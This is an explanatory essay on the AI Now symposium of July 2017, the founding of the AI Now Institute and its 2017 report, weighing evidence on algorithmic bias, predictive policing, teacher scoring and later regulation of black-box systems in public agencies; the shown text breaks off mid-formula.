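# AI Now in 2017: the second symposium and the founding of the institute at NYU

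## The July 2017 symposium and workshop at the MIT Media Lab

AI Now is a research institute in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, such as what happens to workers, defendants or job applicants when an employer or a public agency starts to rely on software that learns from data. The researchers Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker started it as a one-day symposium in July 2016. On 10 July 2017 they held a second symposium at the MIT Media Lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They published a report with ten recommendations on 18 October and opened the AI Now Institute at New York University on 15 November. The institute is now an independent nonprofit.

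In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, "artificial intelligence" mostly meant machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in a large set of past cases and uses them to score or sort new ones. The systems discussed at AI Now ranked teachers, flagged suspects and screened job applicants, often without their knowledge.

The second symposium took place on 10 July 2017. Wright (2017), in *AI Now Initiative Symposium on July 10th, 2017*, announced it almost four weeks ahead on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes computing research. Some later accounts put the symposium in November 2017, probably because the institute opened that month. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, the event on 15 November was a celebration of the new institute.

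### The founders and the first symposium

Both founders worked for large technology companies and kept those jobs when they started AI Now. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research and, according to Microsoft's *Recap* (2016), a senior research fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute. Whittaker had founded Google's Open Research group. The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), published that October, lists Crawford and Whittaker among its four authors, each affiliated with her company, New York University and AI Now.

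The first symposium took place in New York on 7 July 2016. The Information Law Institute organized it with two offices of the Obama White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Economic Council. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* reports that Google Open Research and Microsoft Research supported it. It was the last of four White House workshops on AI. AI Now lists its themes as inequality, labor, ethics and healthcare. A hundred experts met privately during the day and joined a free public program in the evening. NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016) says that the discussion was about decisions to be made over the next five to ten years, and that Crawford asked who would benefit from AI systems, who would control them and who would bear the risk.

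### The closed workshop

The 2017 event followed the same format. AI Now (2017) reports that over 100 experts from industry, universities, civil society and government met privately for the day before the public session. Two philanthropic funders and the Media Lab supported the event. Seats ran out, and MIT Media Lab's *AI Now* (2017) listed a waitlist and a livestream for latecomers.

*AINow Symposium Recap*, by Briana Vecchione, is the fullest participant account of the daytime meeting, the Experts' Workshop. Vecchione held a civic technology fellowship at Microsoft in New York, so she was a sympathetic observer, and her recap reports points from the discussion without saying who made them. Each guest had to arrive with an answer to one question: which issue did "this community most need to address" within the next 12 months? The first symposium had used a much longer horizon of five to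 ten years.

Attendees then gave brief "flash talks" on four themes: bias and inclusion, labor and automation, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance. According to Vecchione, the conversation soon turned to power, particularly how few people have any say in the design of AI systems. Much of the rest concerned algorithmic bias, meaning systematic error or unequal treatment of groups that arises from a system's data, its design or the way people use it. The recap briefly names several forms. Training data can be skewed from the start. A system can also be much less accurate for one group than for another, which an average score will hide. "Cumulative disadvantage" presumably refers to predictions that repeatedly disadvantage the same person, as when someone loses a job because of a poor score in one system and the job loss then lowers their next score. Some researchers wanted mechanisms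 that would correct for historical injustice, not just avoid adding to it.

Participants also made practical requests, including a definition of malpractice in AI, presumably by analogy with medicine or law, where professionals are liable if they fall below an agreed standard. They wanted to understand better how people measure, collect and sample data, and they wanted developers to be more open about a system's goals and the penalty it attaches to errors. A program that predicts who will commit a crime, for example, can flag harmless people or miss dangerous ones, and its developers have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

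The group discussion that followed was looser. One person asked how to "democratize the AI space", and another asked what an algorithmically mediated public space would look like. One contributor said that there was "no silver bullet or perfect fairness" and that designers should start from whoever is least included. Much of this fell short of the prompt, since nobody was going to democratize AI by the summer of 2018. A community of this size could at least have drafted agreed definitions of bias and malpractice in a year.

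The workshop was closed to the public, but AI Now later posted a recording of about three and a half hours, along with a short opening by Crawford and Whittaker, *introduction to the experts workshop*. It also posted separate clips of some speakers from the 2017 event. Molly Wright Steenson, a historian of design and computing, spoke on "what we know about AI", the sociologist Karen Levy on "working with and against AI", and the artist Trevor Paglen on the ethics of machine vision. Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, spoke on public perception. These clips run five to eight minutes each and appear to be the flash talks. A 17-minute question session on labor and automation very likely took place during the day as well, since labor was the only workshop theme without its own evening panel.

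### The public evening

Joi Ito, then the Media Lab's director, welcomed the audience, and the founders followed with a 16-minute talk (Crawford and Whittaker, 2017, *AI Now 2017 Symposium*). They drew all their examples from the previous twelve months and used them to introduce three panels, one each on the state of research, policy and law.

The research panel, "Bias Traps in AI", ran for about half an hour and was billed as presenting the latest findings and explaining why bias matters to real people. The founders had already told the audience that computer scientists were publishing far more on fairness than before, but disagreed about what to do and whether bias could ever be removed entirely.

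More recent events prompted "Governance Gaps Under Trump". The White House had been a host a year earlier, but Crawford and Whittaker now said "that process has stalled". They said OSTP had stopped working on AI policy and no other part of the administration was making up for it. A month later, PBS's *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?* (2017) largely supported their account. It reported that no serving White House official had attended the symposium, that OSTP had neither a director nor a chief technology officer, and that most of its AI specialists had left without being replaced. OSTP declined to comment because its policy lead for AI was away for an extended period. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had told the news site Axios that AI's effect on jobs was 50 to 100 years off and "not even on my radar screen". Experts who contributed to the Obama administration's 2016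 report had expected large changes within 10 to 20 years.

"Stalled" described OSTP fairly but was a little strong for Washington as a whole. The interagency subcommittee that had coordinated the 2016 reports still existed, with a mandate renewed through January 2018. Congress and the Department of Transportation were working on policy for driverless cars and drones, and Senator Maria Cantwell was preparing a proposal for a federal advisory committee on AI. Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor who was helping Cantwell with the proposal, told PBS that the issue with the new administration was more the lack of a plan for AI than hostility to it.

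Current and former federal officials also spoke at the Media Lab. Terrell McSweeny, a sitting member of the Federal Trade Commission, asked when government and civil society would begin to decide which choices stay with humans and which go to machines. Nicole Wong, who had been a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, described a problem with consent. Privacy practice in the United States relies on notice, in which a company tells people what it will do with their data and they agree or decline. But companies that train AI systems often gather the data first and find uses for it afterwards. Wong asked how she could give notice "when I don't know what I want your data for". She suggested that, as a first step, government draw up a checklist for judging AI tools. She said that friends still inside the Trump administration saw some positive signals, but that there was also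 "a dismissiveness of regulation and of ethical guidance".

Vanita Gupta, a former senior Justice Department official, said that the private sector "will need to step up" if the White House would not lead. Calo gave PBS two reasons for doubting that this would be enough. First, new industries have often written their own ethical codes, which later conflicted with competition law. Second, a government without its own experts has to take advice from interested parties, which can leave it paralyzed or, just as bad, too quick to believe industry.

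The last panel was "Rights and Liberties in an Automated World". Crawford and Whittaker had introduced it in *this moment in artificial intelligence* by discussing the spread of automated policing. Recordings of short talks by the anthropologist Genevieve Bell and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who had studied algorithms in bail decisions, carry the panel's title. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was almost certainly on the panel too, because the talk he gave that day opens by repeating its title. The ACLU published a version of the talk, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, identifies Wizner as the author and as director of the ACLU's Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project.

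Wizner used the history of the internet to argue for acting early on AI, while there was still time. He said Silicon Valley had first persuaded legislators that it was too early to regulate because rules would stifle innovation, and then, almost immediately, that it was too late because rules would break the internet. By the time the public understood the bargain, the business of collecting personal data was so entrenched that reforming it would take a "Herculean" effort.

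He named three values at risk. Comprehensive tracking threatens liberty. Automated decisions that copy an unequal world, while looking impartial, threaten equality. The third was due process, which in law is the right to notice of a government decision against one and a fair chance to contest it. Wizner's worry here was the black box system, one whose workings or test results neither the people it affects nor outside reviewers can examine. A defendant whom such a system scores as dangerous has nothing to argue with. (Wizner used the term more broadly than a court would. Two of his examples, home loans and job offers, are usually private decisions, which the constitutional right does not reach.)

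Wizner talked mostly about surveillance. He expected AI systems to make errors. He showed a brochure from a rest area in New York State on the "8 signs of terrorism", one of which was "putting people into position and moving them around", and asked how smart a camera could be if people with ideas like that programmed it. But unlike people who think of AI's harms mainly as errors, he was at least as worried about a world that tracked and analyzed all his public movements correctly. A more accurate camera would not address that worry. His other example was the color-coded terror alert. Once officials adopt a scale of threat, people argue about which color is right and stop asking whether terrorism deserves that much alarm.

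This is in tension with the evening's first panel. Research that makes face recognition work equally well on every group removes one injustice, but it also gives the police a better tool. Wizner instead defended inefficiency, calling the Bill of Rights "an anti-efficiency manifesto". Warrants, juries and defense lawyers all slow the state down on purpose. That principle does not settle which inefficiencies are worth keeping, and Wizner claimed only that some are, "in some contexts".

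### The announcement and the press

Crawford and Whittaker had ended their opening talk with news. They were launching a research institute in New York, with the ACLU as its first partner. They named a city and no university. The name they gave it, the AI Now Initiative, was already in use for the project that was running the symposium, so the novelty lay in the plan for a permanent research body. It would do empirical work in four areas, and these differ from the workshop's four themes in one place, which accounts of the event easily blur:

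| Occasion | Themes |
|---|---|
| Symposium, July 2016 | Inequality; labor; ethics; healthcare |
| Experts' Workshop, 10 July 2017 | Bias and inclusion; labor and automation; rights and liberties; ethics and governance |
| Public panels, 10 July 2017 | Bias; governance; rights and liberties |
| Research areas of the planned institute | Bias and inclusion; labor change and automation; basic rights and liberties; critical infrastructure and safety |

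Both sides said little about the aims of the partnership. Crawford and Whittaker said that the ACLU was committed to understanding how advanced computation affects civil liberties. In a single sentence above Wizner's text, the ACLU said that AI Now was working with it to explore the social and economic implications of AI. Wizner's talk is a better guide to what the ACLU hoped to gain: strong legal protections while the technology was still young, and systems that people could scrutinize and challenge.

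Two days after the event, Will Knight covered the launch for *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine that MIT owns. *Biased Algorithms Are Everywhere, and No One Seems to Care* (Knight, 2017) quoted an email in which the founders wrote that it was "still early days for understanding algorithmic bias" and pointed to flawed systems for ranking teachers and to gender bias in language software. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, added that people trust algorithms too much because they expect mathematics to remove human prejudice. Knight described the new venture as an effort with the ACLU "to identify and highlight algorithmic bias", one of the venture's four research areas. The article also said that neither the companies responsible nor the government was interested in the problem. The founders had been more positive at the event, where they spoke of a big spike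 in research on bias and of "signs of progress" in the field.

PBS covered the symposium in an article about whether government could keep pace with AI. Near the end, the article mentioned the planned center, along with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, as one of several efforts outside government. It also quoted Latanya Sweeney of Harvard, who wanted elected officials "controlling those norms, not the technology itself". Sweeney had made that remark at the first symposium a year earlier, and GeekWire reported it then.

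## The founders' case: study AI where it is already in use

In their opening talk at the July symposium, Crawford and Whittaker argued that AI was already in use, mostly in places where few people looked for it. It ran in "banal back-end systems" and in institutions that decide who gets a job or leaves jail. Nobody had measured its effects there, and computer scientists could not do so alone, because the effects depended on laws, workplaces and habits as well as code. Crawford and Whittaker therefore planned an institute that would also bring in lawyers and social scientists.

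Many of their examples came from law enforcement. Palantir, a data-analysis company, was building a platform for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that would let ten thousand agents at a time search people's addresses, workplaces, social networks and biometric data. The founders warned that it could drive mass deportation. In the 2017 Report, Campolo and colleagues add that the Obama administration first procured the platform in 2014. Taser, the stun-gun maker, had renamed itself Axon and was trying to add real-time face recognition to police body cameras. Neither product was running yet, so both are better evidence of where agencies were heading than of how they were already using AI.

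The AI Now Institute supported its argument about measurement with a comparison to medicine. A new drug has to pass trials before it goes on sale, and monitoring continues afterwards. In *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies*, a post published with the report on 18 October, the institute asked for the same caution with AI in high-stakes fields. It objected that the industry had no standard way to test or audit these systems and was introducing them in courts, hospitals, banks and schools all at once. It did not accuse anyone of willful misuse.

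Risk scores in criminal courts show why testing AI takes more than computer science. Suppose software scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, and judges jail the ones with high scores. As Campolo and colleagues note, this makes it hard to measure how accurate the scores were, since nobody learns whether the jailed defendants would have reoffended if released. Anyone interpreting the figures has to know how judges use the scores.

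### Chicago's "heat list"

The founders' main example of a failed system was predictive policing in Chicago. They used it to illustrate automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's decision because it seems more objective, even when it is wrong. According to Crawford and Whittaker, researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, had found the system "completely ineffective at reducing violent crime". Its only significant effect was to increase harassment and arrests of people on the "heat list", but the police used it anyway. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s, had a similar worry when he saw how readily people trusted such a simple program.

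*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of the list, which the police issued in March 2013. The list was based on a simple model built by the Illinois Institute of Technology. For each person with an arrest record, the model counted how many of their past co-arrestees had later become homicide victims, and how many co-arrestees of those co-arrestees had. It covered five years and gave recent links more weight. The score estimated a person's risk of being killed, not of killing someone else. Police headquarters adjusted the ranking by hand, put 426 people on the list and left district commanders to decide what to do about them.

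Chicago did not choose the 426 at random, so the researchers built a comparison group. They took 17,754 people who had at least one such link to a homicide victim and weighted them to resemble the listed people in age, arrest history and other respects. After weighting, the group was statistically equivalent to 273 people. Over the following year, the people on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting. Across the city, monthly homicides fell by about four after the list came out. But the researchers found a similar drop when they reran the calculation with false start dates up to six months earlier, which means the decline had begun before the list existed. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year, three were on the list.

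"Ineffective" is fair. CEBCP's *Individuals*, an entry in a catalog of policing research, rates the study as rigorous and its result as "No evidence of effect". "Completely" goes too far, partly because a study with so few deaths could easily miss a modest benefit, but more because the police hardly tried to prevent anything. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings. In more than two-thirds of the presentations, nobody mentioned the list. Commanders got almost no guidance, and most just told their officers to make contact with the people on the list. The researchers could not tell whether the idea was bad or whether Chicago had never really put it into practice.

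The claim about harassment and arrest needs more correction. The study measured contact with the police, which can be friendly or hostile. Listed people were 39% more likely to have some recorded interaction with officers, but there was no significant difference in arrests overall. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for shootings, though that figure is based on only nine people, against five in the matched group. The police department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped to catch more perpetrators, as the researchers say, but officers were also using a list of likely victims to find suspects.

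Chicago is therefore a poor example of automation bias, since most commanders gave the computer little attention, but a much better example of why the founders wanted to study AI where it is already in use. A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed how officers used the list. The researchers learned this by combining statistics with interviews and observation.

Campolo and colleagues tell a related story about the Book of Life, a population registry that IBM helped apartheid South Africa build between 1967 and 1983. The registry did a great deal of harm despite constant technical problems, because the government used it to force people out of their homes and into segregated neighborhoods before eventually giving it up.

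### Faces and words

The founders also attacked a paper by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who claimed that software could tell from a headshot, with 90% accuracy, whether someone was a convicted criminal. Wu and Zhang used photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of them from police sources. The founders quoted the accuracy figure correctly, but it is less impressive than it sounds. A program that called every man in the sample innocent would have scored 61%. The sample also contained a far larger share of criminals than an ordinary crowd does. If one man in 100 had a conviction, and the software were wrong about 10% of both the convicted and the unconvicted, it would correctly flag 90 men out of 10,000 and wrongly flag 990.

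Even the 90% may not reflect anything about criminals' faces. The other men's pictures came from the internet, so the software may partly have learned to tell one kind of photograph from another. Convictions also depend on decisions by police and courts. If they are quicker to suspect men with certain faces, a program trained on convictions will reproduce that bias. Wu and Zhang defended themselves by saying that "like most technologies, machine learning is neutral". Campolo and colleagues agree instead with critics at Google and elsewhere who compared such systems to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from facial features. The founders did not show that any police force used the method, which came from a research paper.

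Police already used face recognition. Crawford and Whittaker said that more than half of US adults had their image "stored in a law enforcement database", and asked what due process would mean for people whom a system could look up before anyone suspected them. They gave no source, but the figure probably comes from *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 study by Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, which estimated that police face-recognition networks covered 117 million adults, or about half. Many of those adults were included because police could search state driver's license photos. "Stored" is a little misleading, since a motor vehicle department often held the picture. The founders' question still applies, because a search of license photos includes people with no criminal record.

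Their evidence on language came from word embeddings, a standard tool in 2017. A program reads a large body of text and represents each word as a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. Researchers can then measure how close any two words are. Some of the gendered links they found are harmless, such as "female" with "queen", but others are stereotypes. Campolo and colleagues cite work in which "female" was close to "receptionist", while "man" and typically male names were close to programming and engineering.

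These studies measured associations inside a model, and none showed that such an association had led an employer to reject a woman. In its summary, the 2017 Report says the harm depends on someone using such a model for hiring or education. Later it asserts that "such biases have daily, real-world impacts", but the research it cites is on search results and advertisements, which come from different systems.

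The word associations also illustrate two meanings of "bias" that the report distinguishes. In statistics, bias is an error in an estimate, for example because some people were more likely than others to end up in the sample. In law and ordinary speech, it means prejudice. A model may describe quite accurately how people write about women, and so have little statistical bias, but a company that used it to rank job applicants would be treating women unfairly. Campolo and colleagues use the second meaning in their chapter on bias. They also point out that unfairness can be profitable, because a lender that gets better at spotting risky borrowers will earn more on its loans while leaving the most precarious people without credit.

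### From lost jobs to power at work

On labor, Campolo and colleagues start with how many jobs machines would destroy, the question that dominated the news. They cite the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, which estimated that few jobs could be automated completely, but that in 60% of occupations machines could take over about a third of the activities. They also cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who studied US labor markets from 1990 to 2007 and estimated that robots had eliminated between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs. That is roughly 21,000 to 39,000 jobs a year, a small number for the US economy. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, objected that the measured effects were local and that the press had distorted them.

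Neither estimate settles much about AI. McKinsey's describes what is technically possible, which employers may not find worth doing, and Acemoglu and Restrepo studied robots in a period before the recent advances in machine learning. Campolo and colleagues wanted better data, citing a National Academies report that found federal statistics too limited to show how technology was changing work.

They then turn to people who keep their jobs. Software was already helping to hire, schedule, monitor and dismiss workers, and the report argues that this shifted power toward employers whether or not the number of jobs changed. Its main evidence is a study of Uber drivers by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, who found that a driver had about 15 seconds to accept a ride and could not see the passenger's destination. Drivers therefore could not avoid short trips that would lose them money, while Uber could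 promise almost every passenger a quick pickup. Uber settled this conflict of interest in its own favor through the design of the app, and drivers had nobody to bargain with.

Earlier research had found that taxi drivers often set a round sum to earn in a day and go home when they reach it. Uber wanted cars on the road even when demand was low and drivers earned less. According to a *New York Times* investigation that the report cites, when Uber wanted drivers to keep driving, it sent them messages saying they were close to an earnings target. The drivers did not know they were part of an experiment.

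Campolo and colleagues acknowledge that bosses have always watched and pushed their workers, but they see two differences with software of this kind. It needs constant data about workers, which makes surveillance normal, and it lets a company act on each person's habits instead of a general theory about what motivates people. Their other examples include Veriato, whose program took periodic screenshots of employees' monitors and scored the mood of their emails, and scheduling software that kept shop workers on call because it predicted customer numbers hour by hour. They conclude that workers and unions should help design such systems and have a say in whether employers use them.

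There is strong evidence that Uber knew more than its drivers, but the evidence that its messages worked is weaker, since the report doesn't give figures for how many drivers stayed on the road or what they lost by doing so. According to the report, drivers also quickly abandoned their earnings targets in favor of working when demand was high, so a reminder of a target may have had little effect on many of them. The argument is about who holds the data and writes the rules, and a simple program can shift power as effectively as a sophisticated one, so it matters less that reminding someone they are $10 short of a goal takes little artificial intelligence.

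### Two forecasts

In July, Crawford and Whittaker quoted two predictions that can now be partly checked. Garry Mathiason, a partner at the employment law firm Littler Mendelson, had presented research predicting that 80% of US companies would use AI in recruiting and hiring within five years (by 2022). That figure was much too high if it covers all US companies, since Census Bureau surveys taken after 2022 still found only a minority using AI for any purpose. But most businesses are small and seldom hire, and the share is surely higher among the large employers that Littler advises.

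The other forecast was that robots would make up 25% of Dubai's police by 2030, "if all goes according to plan". Dubai had put its first robot officer on duty a few weeks before the symposium. The deadline is still a few years away, but no police force in the world is close to the one robot for every three human officers that the target would require. The founders would have done better to treat this official ambition as publicity.

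These two mistakes do little to weaken the founders' case, which was about systems already in use. But they suggest that the founders were more willing to doubt claims about how well AI worked than claims about how fast it would spread.

### The ten recommendations

The 2017 Report opens with ten recommendations. The first and most radical is that public agencies in high-stakes areas such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education should stop using black box systems, whether bought, licensed or built in-house. Campolo and colleagues base this on due process. Agencies could still use AI systems that they opened to public auditing, testing and review and that met accountability standards. The AI Now Institute called the recommendation a "significant shift" and noted that the New York City Council was already considering a bill on transparency and testing.

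Four recommendations cover AI systems before and after release. Companies should run rigorous trials before releasing systems and publish their methods and results (2). They should keep monitoring them after release in different settings and communities, giving priority to the experience of marginalized groups where the stakes are high (3). The field should develop standards for recording where training data came from and how people have used it (5), and standards for auditing systems in everyday use (7).

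Companies cannot run proper trials until someone defines what a proper trial is. The AI Now Institute admitted that the field was "a long way from standardized methods" and argued that companies should therefore publish their tests so that others could criticize and improve them. It put the main burden on developers because they made the profits. It also suggested that companies selling general-purpose components, such as face recognition or emotion detection, could license them only for approved uses.

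The report recommends more research and policy-making on the use of AI to manage, monitor and hire workers (4). The AI Now Institute gave the example of HireVue, whose software analyzed job applicants' speech, tone and body language on video and compared them with those of a company's "top performers". If those performers are mostly alike, the software may favor applicants who resemble them. The recommendation is milder than the chapter it is based on and omits the chapter's call for unions to help design these systems.

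Under Recommendation 6, researchers should look beyond technical fixes for bias. Schools, hospitals and courts have their own histories of discrimination and of efforts to fight it, and a programmer who does not know that history may make a system better at the wrong task. Critics disputed this recommendation and the first one more than the rest.

Two recommendations concern who works in AI. Under recommendation 8, companies, universities and conferences should release data on how many women and members of minorities take part. Campolo and colleagues report that women made up about 18% of US computer science graduates but only 11% of computer engineers. Those figures cover computing in general, and the lack of separate numbers for AI was one reason for the recommendation. Under recommendation 9, the industry should hire experts from outside computer science and give them power over decisions.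 That power is the important part, since a company can easily employ a sociologist and ignore the advice.

The last recommendation is that codes of ethics should come with strong oversight and accountability (10). Several bodies had written such codes, including the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. Campolo and colleagues objected that the codes assumed companies would follow them voluntarily, and that nobody tracked whether they did. But the recommendation does not say who should oversee the codes. In July, Crawford and Whittaker had mentioned one candidate, a National Algorithm Safety Board that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had proposed, but none of the ten recommendations calls for such a board or any other new regulator.

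## Where others disagreed: black boxes, technical repair and distant risks

### Should agencies stop using black box systems?

The AI Now Institute worded its first recommendation more strongly in its press release than in its report. In the 2017 Report, Campolo and colleagues wrote that agencies "should no longer use" black box systems, but under the qualifier "at a minimum" an agency could keep software that it opened to outside review. In the press release, the AI Now Institute (2017) called on agencies to "immediately cease" using such systems, and Whittaker wanted them to stop "until we have methods for ensuring basic safety and fairness". Since nobody had yet developed standard tests, this amounted to a ban with no end date.

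Crawford sounded more flexible in remarks that the AI Now Institute reproduced on its website. Crawford said an agency could disclose how a system performs without disclosing its code, which is sometimes a company's intellectual property. The goal was "equivalent due-process protections for algorithmic decisions as for human decisions".

The best argument against a ban also begins with human decisions. Nobody can inspect a judge's reasoning either, and judges make mistakes. Sendhil Mullainathan, who spoke at the July symposium, had just measured how many in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which first circulated in February 2017. The study compared New York City judges with an algorithm on about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The judges had to decide who would wait for trial in jail. New York law let them consider only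 the risk that a defendant would miss a court date, so the algorithm predicted that risk.

As Campolo and colleagues had pointed out, no one knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The economists partly got around this problem by using the differences between judges. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behavior was on record. The algorithm then picked additional people from this group to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. The researchers could then compare the algorithm's additional choices with the stricter judge's.

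The algorithm chose much better than the judges. They had released almost half of the defendants it rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. In one simulation, following the algorithm cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more missed appearances. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. But the simulation assumed that everyone obeyed the algorithm, and officials often don't, as Chicago's heat list showed. Mullainathan still stood by the basic finding in a later paper, which describes judges releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

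This argument counts against the press release more than the report. The economists published their method and tested it on cases that had not been used to train the algorithm, so their tool was not the unreviewed software that Campolo and colleagues had in mind. An immediate ban on all unreviewed software would still have a drawback, though, if agencies went back to unaided judgment.

The Houston teachers' case was about whether one person can check one score, which no average can show. From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that compared the growth in their students' test scores with the statewide average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its formulas as trade secrets and would not show them even to the district, which never audited the scores. The district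 told teachers that it could not correct a single mistaken score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other teachers' results.

Nine teachers and their union sued, and on 4 May 2017, two months before the symposium, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith let one of their claims go forward. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas said that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The main precedent involved two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the samples were gone. They had been entitled to more than a general description of the laboratory's methods, and Smith applied the same reasoning to the general description of EVAAS given to teachers. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. If secret software cannot satisfy due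 process, the agency has to give up the policy.

Smith rejected the other claims, including the claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for firing anyone. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so Houston's teachers had no right to a good measure of teaching, only a right to check that their scores were calculated correctly.

The case ended in October 2017, the month of AI Now's report. According to Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop firing teachers on the basis of "unverifiable" scores. It had already dropped its contract with SAS in 2016. The teachers' national union gives the exact condition in the AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*: the district may not use a score to fire a teacher as long as the teacher cannot independently test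 or challenge it. That is very close to the minimum in recommendation 1. (The union sued again in August 2023 over a new evaluation system, and Community Impact's *Houston ISD adopts state-approved teacher evaluation system in response to lawsuit* (2023) reports that the district switched to a state-approved one about a week later.)

The parties settled, so there was no final judgment, and the opinion does not bind other courts. Smith also noted a 2016 case that had gone the other way, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a proprietary risk score in sentencing because the score did not determine the sentence.

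The Houston case also shows a weakness in Crawford's compromise. A teacher could not have learned from figures on EVAAS's performance across Texas whether SAS had used the right students' results. Publishing a system's performance without its code can show that the system deserves to be in use, but a person facing dismissal or jail also needs the data and rules behind their own score.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen something weaker than either version of the recommendation. The New York City bill that AI Now had welcomed would originally have made agencies publish source code. The version the council passed in December 2017 instead created a task force, which included Whittaker. Task force members complained that the city would not give them a list of the systems it used.

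At the end of 2026, US federal agencies work under an April 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, that sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition, which covers systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, monitor them and keep them under human oversight. They had 365 days to comply, and JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* adds that they must publicly disclose any waivers.

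An agency that could not comply by 3 April 2026 was supposed to stop using the system. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had complied, some had reclassified systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Classification matters because agencies do it themselves. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the strict category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A month later an inspector general told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact systems better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

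These are real duties, and nothing like them existed in 2017. But agencies largely test their own systems, whereas AI Now wanted the public to be able to test them. The memorandum also covers only federal agencies, so it would not have helped the teachers in Houston or anyone on Chicago's heat list.

The European Union's AI Act requires more. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they deploy it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, authorities must also register the systems they use in an EU database and explain a system's role to people whom a decision seriously harms. Police and migration agencies register in a section that the public cannot see.

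Most of this has yet to take effect. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and policing, postponed from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, though in the original act that date applied to systems already on the market before the rules began.

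The delay came partly from a problem that would have been familiar to AI Now. Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for defining how developers should show that a high-risk system complies, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) objects from the opposite position. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gave lawmakers more time.

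The harm from a ban on black boxes depends on whether secret systems predict better than open ones. Agencies could find out by running both on the same cases and counting the errors that people catch once they can see their own data. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of past convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, the proprietary score in the Wisconsin case. A court that replaced COMPAS with that formula would have lost almost no accuracy and could have shown every defendant the calculation. The report's version of recommendation 1 therefore holds up well, but the press release asked agencies to give up tools before anyone had checked whether the alternative was worse.

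### Can engineers repair bias?

COMPAS was also the subject of the best-known dispute about algorithmic bias. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Of the defendants who did not reoffend over the next two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of those who were Black as higher risk, compared with 23% of those who were white. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants, since roughly six in ten people with one in each group went on to reoffend.

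Both sides' numbers were correct, and a hypothetical example shows how that is possible. Suppose that in each of two groups, a score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
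| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend in total | 500 | 800 |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 10% |

A person in group A who will never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in group B. Northpointe would point out that flags are right 60% of the time in both groups, while ProPublica would point to the last row.

The gap follows from the arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders the score catches and *v* the share of flags that are right, then

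false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

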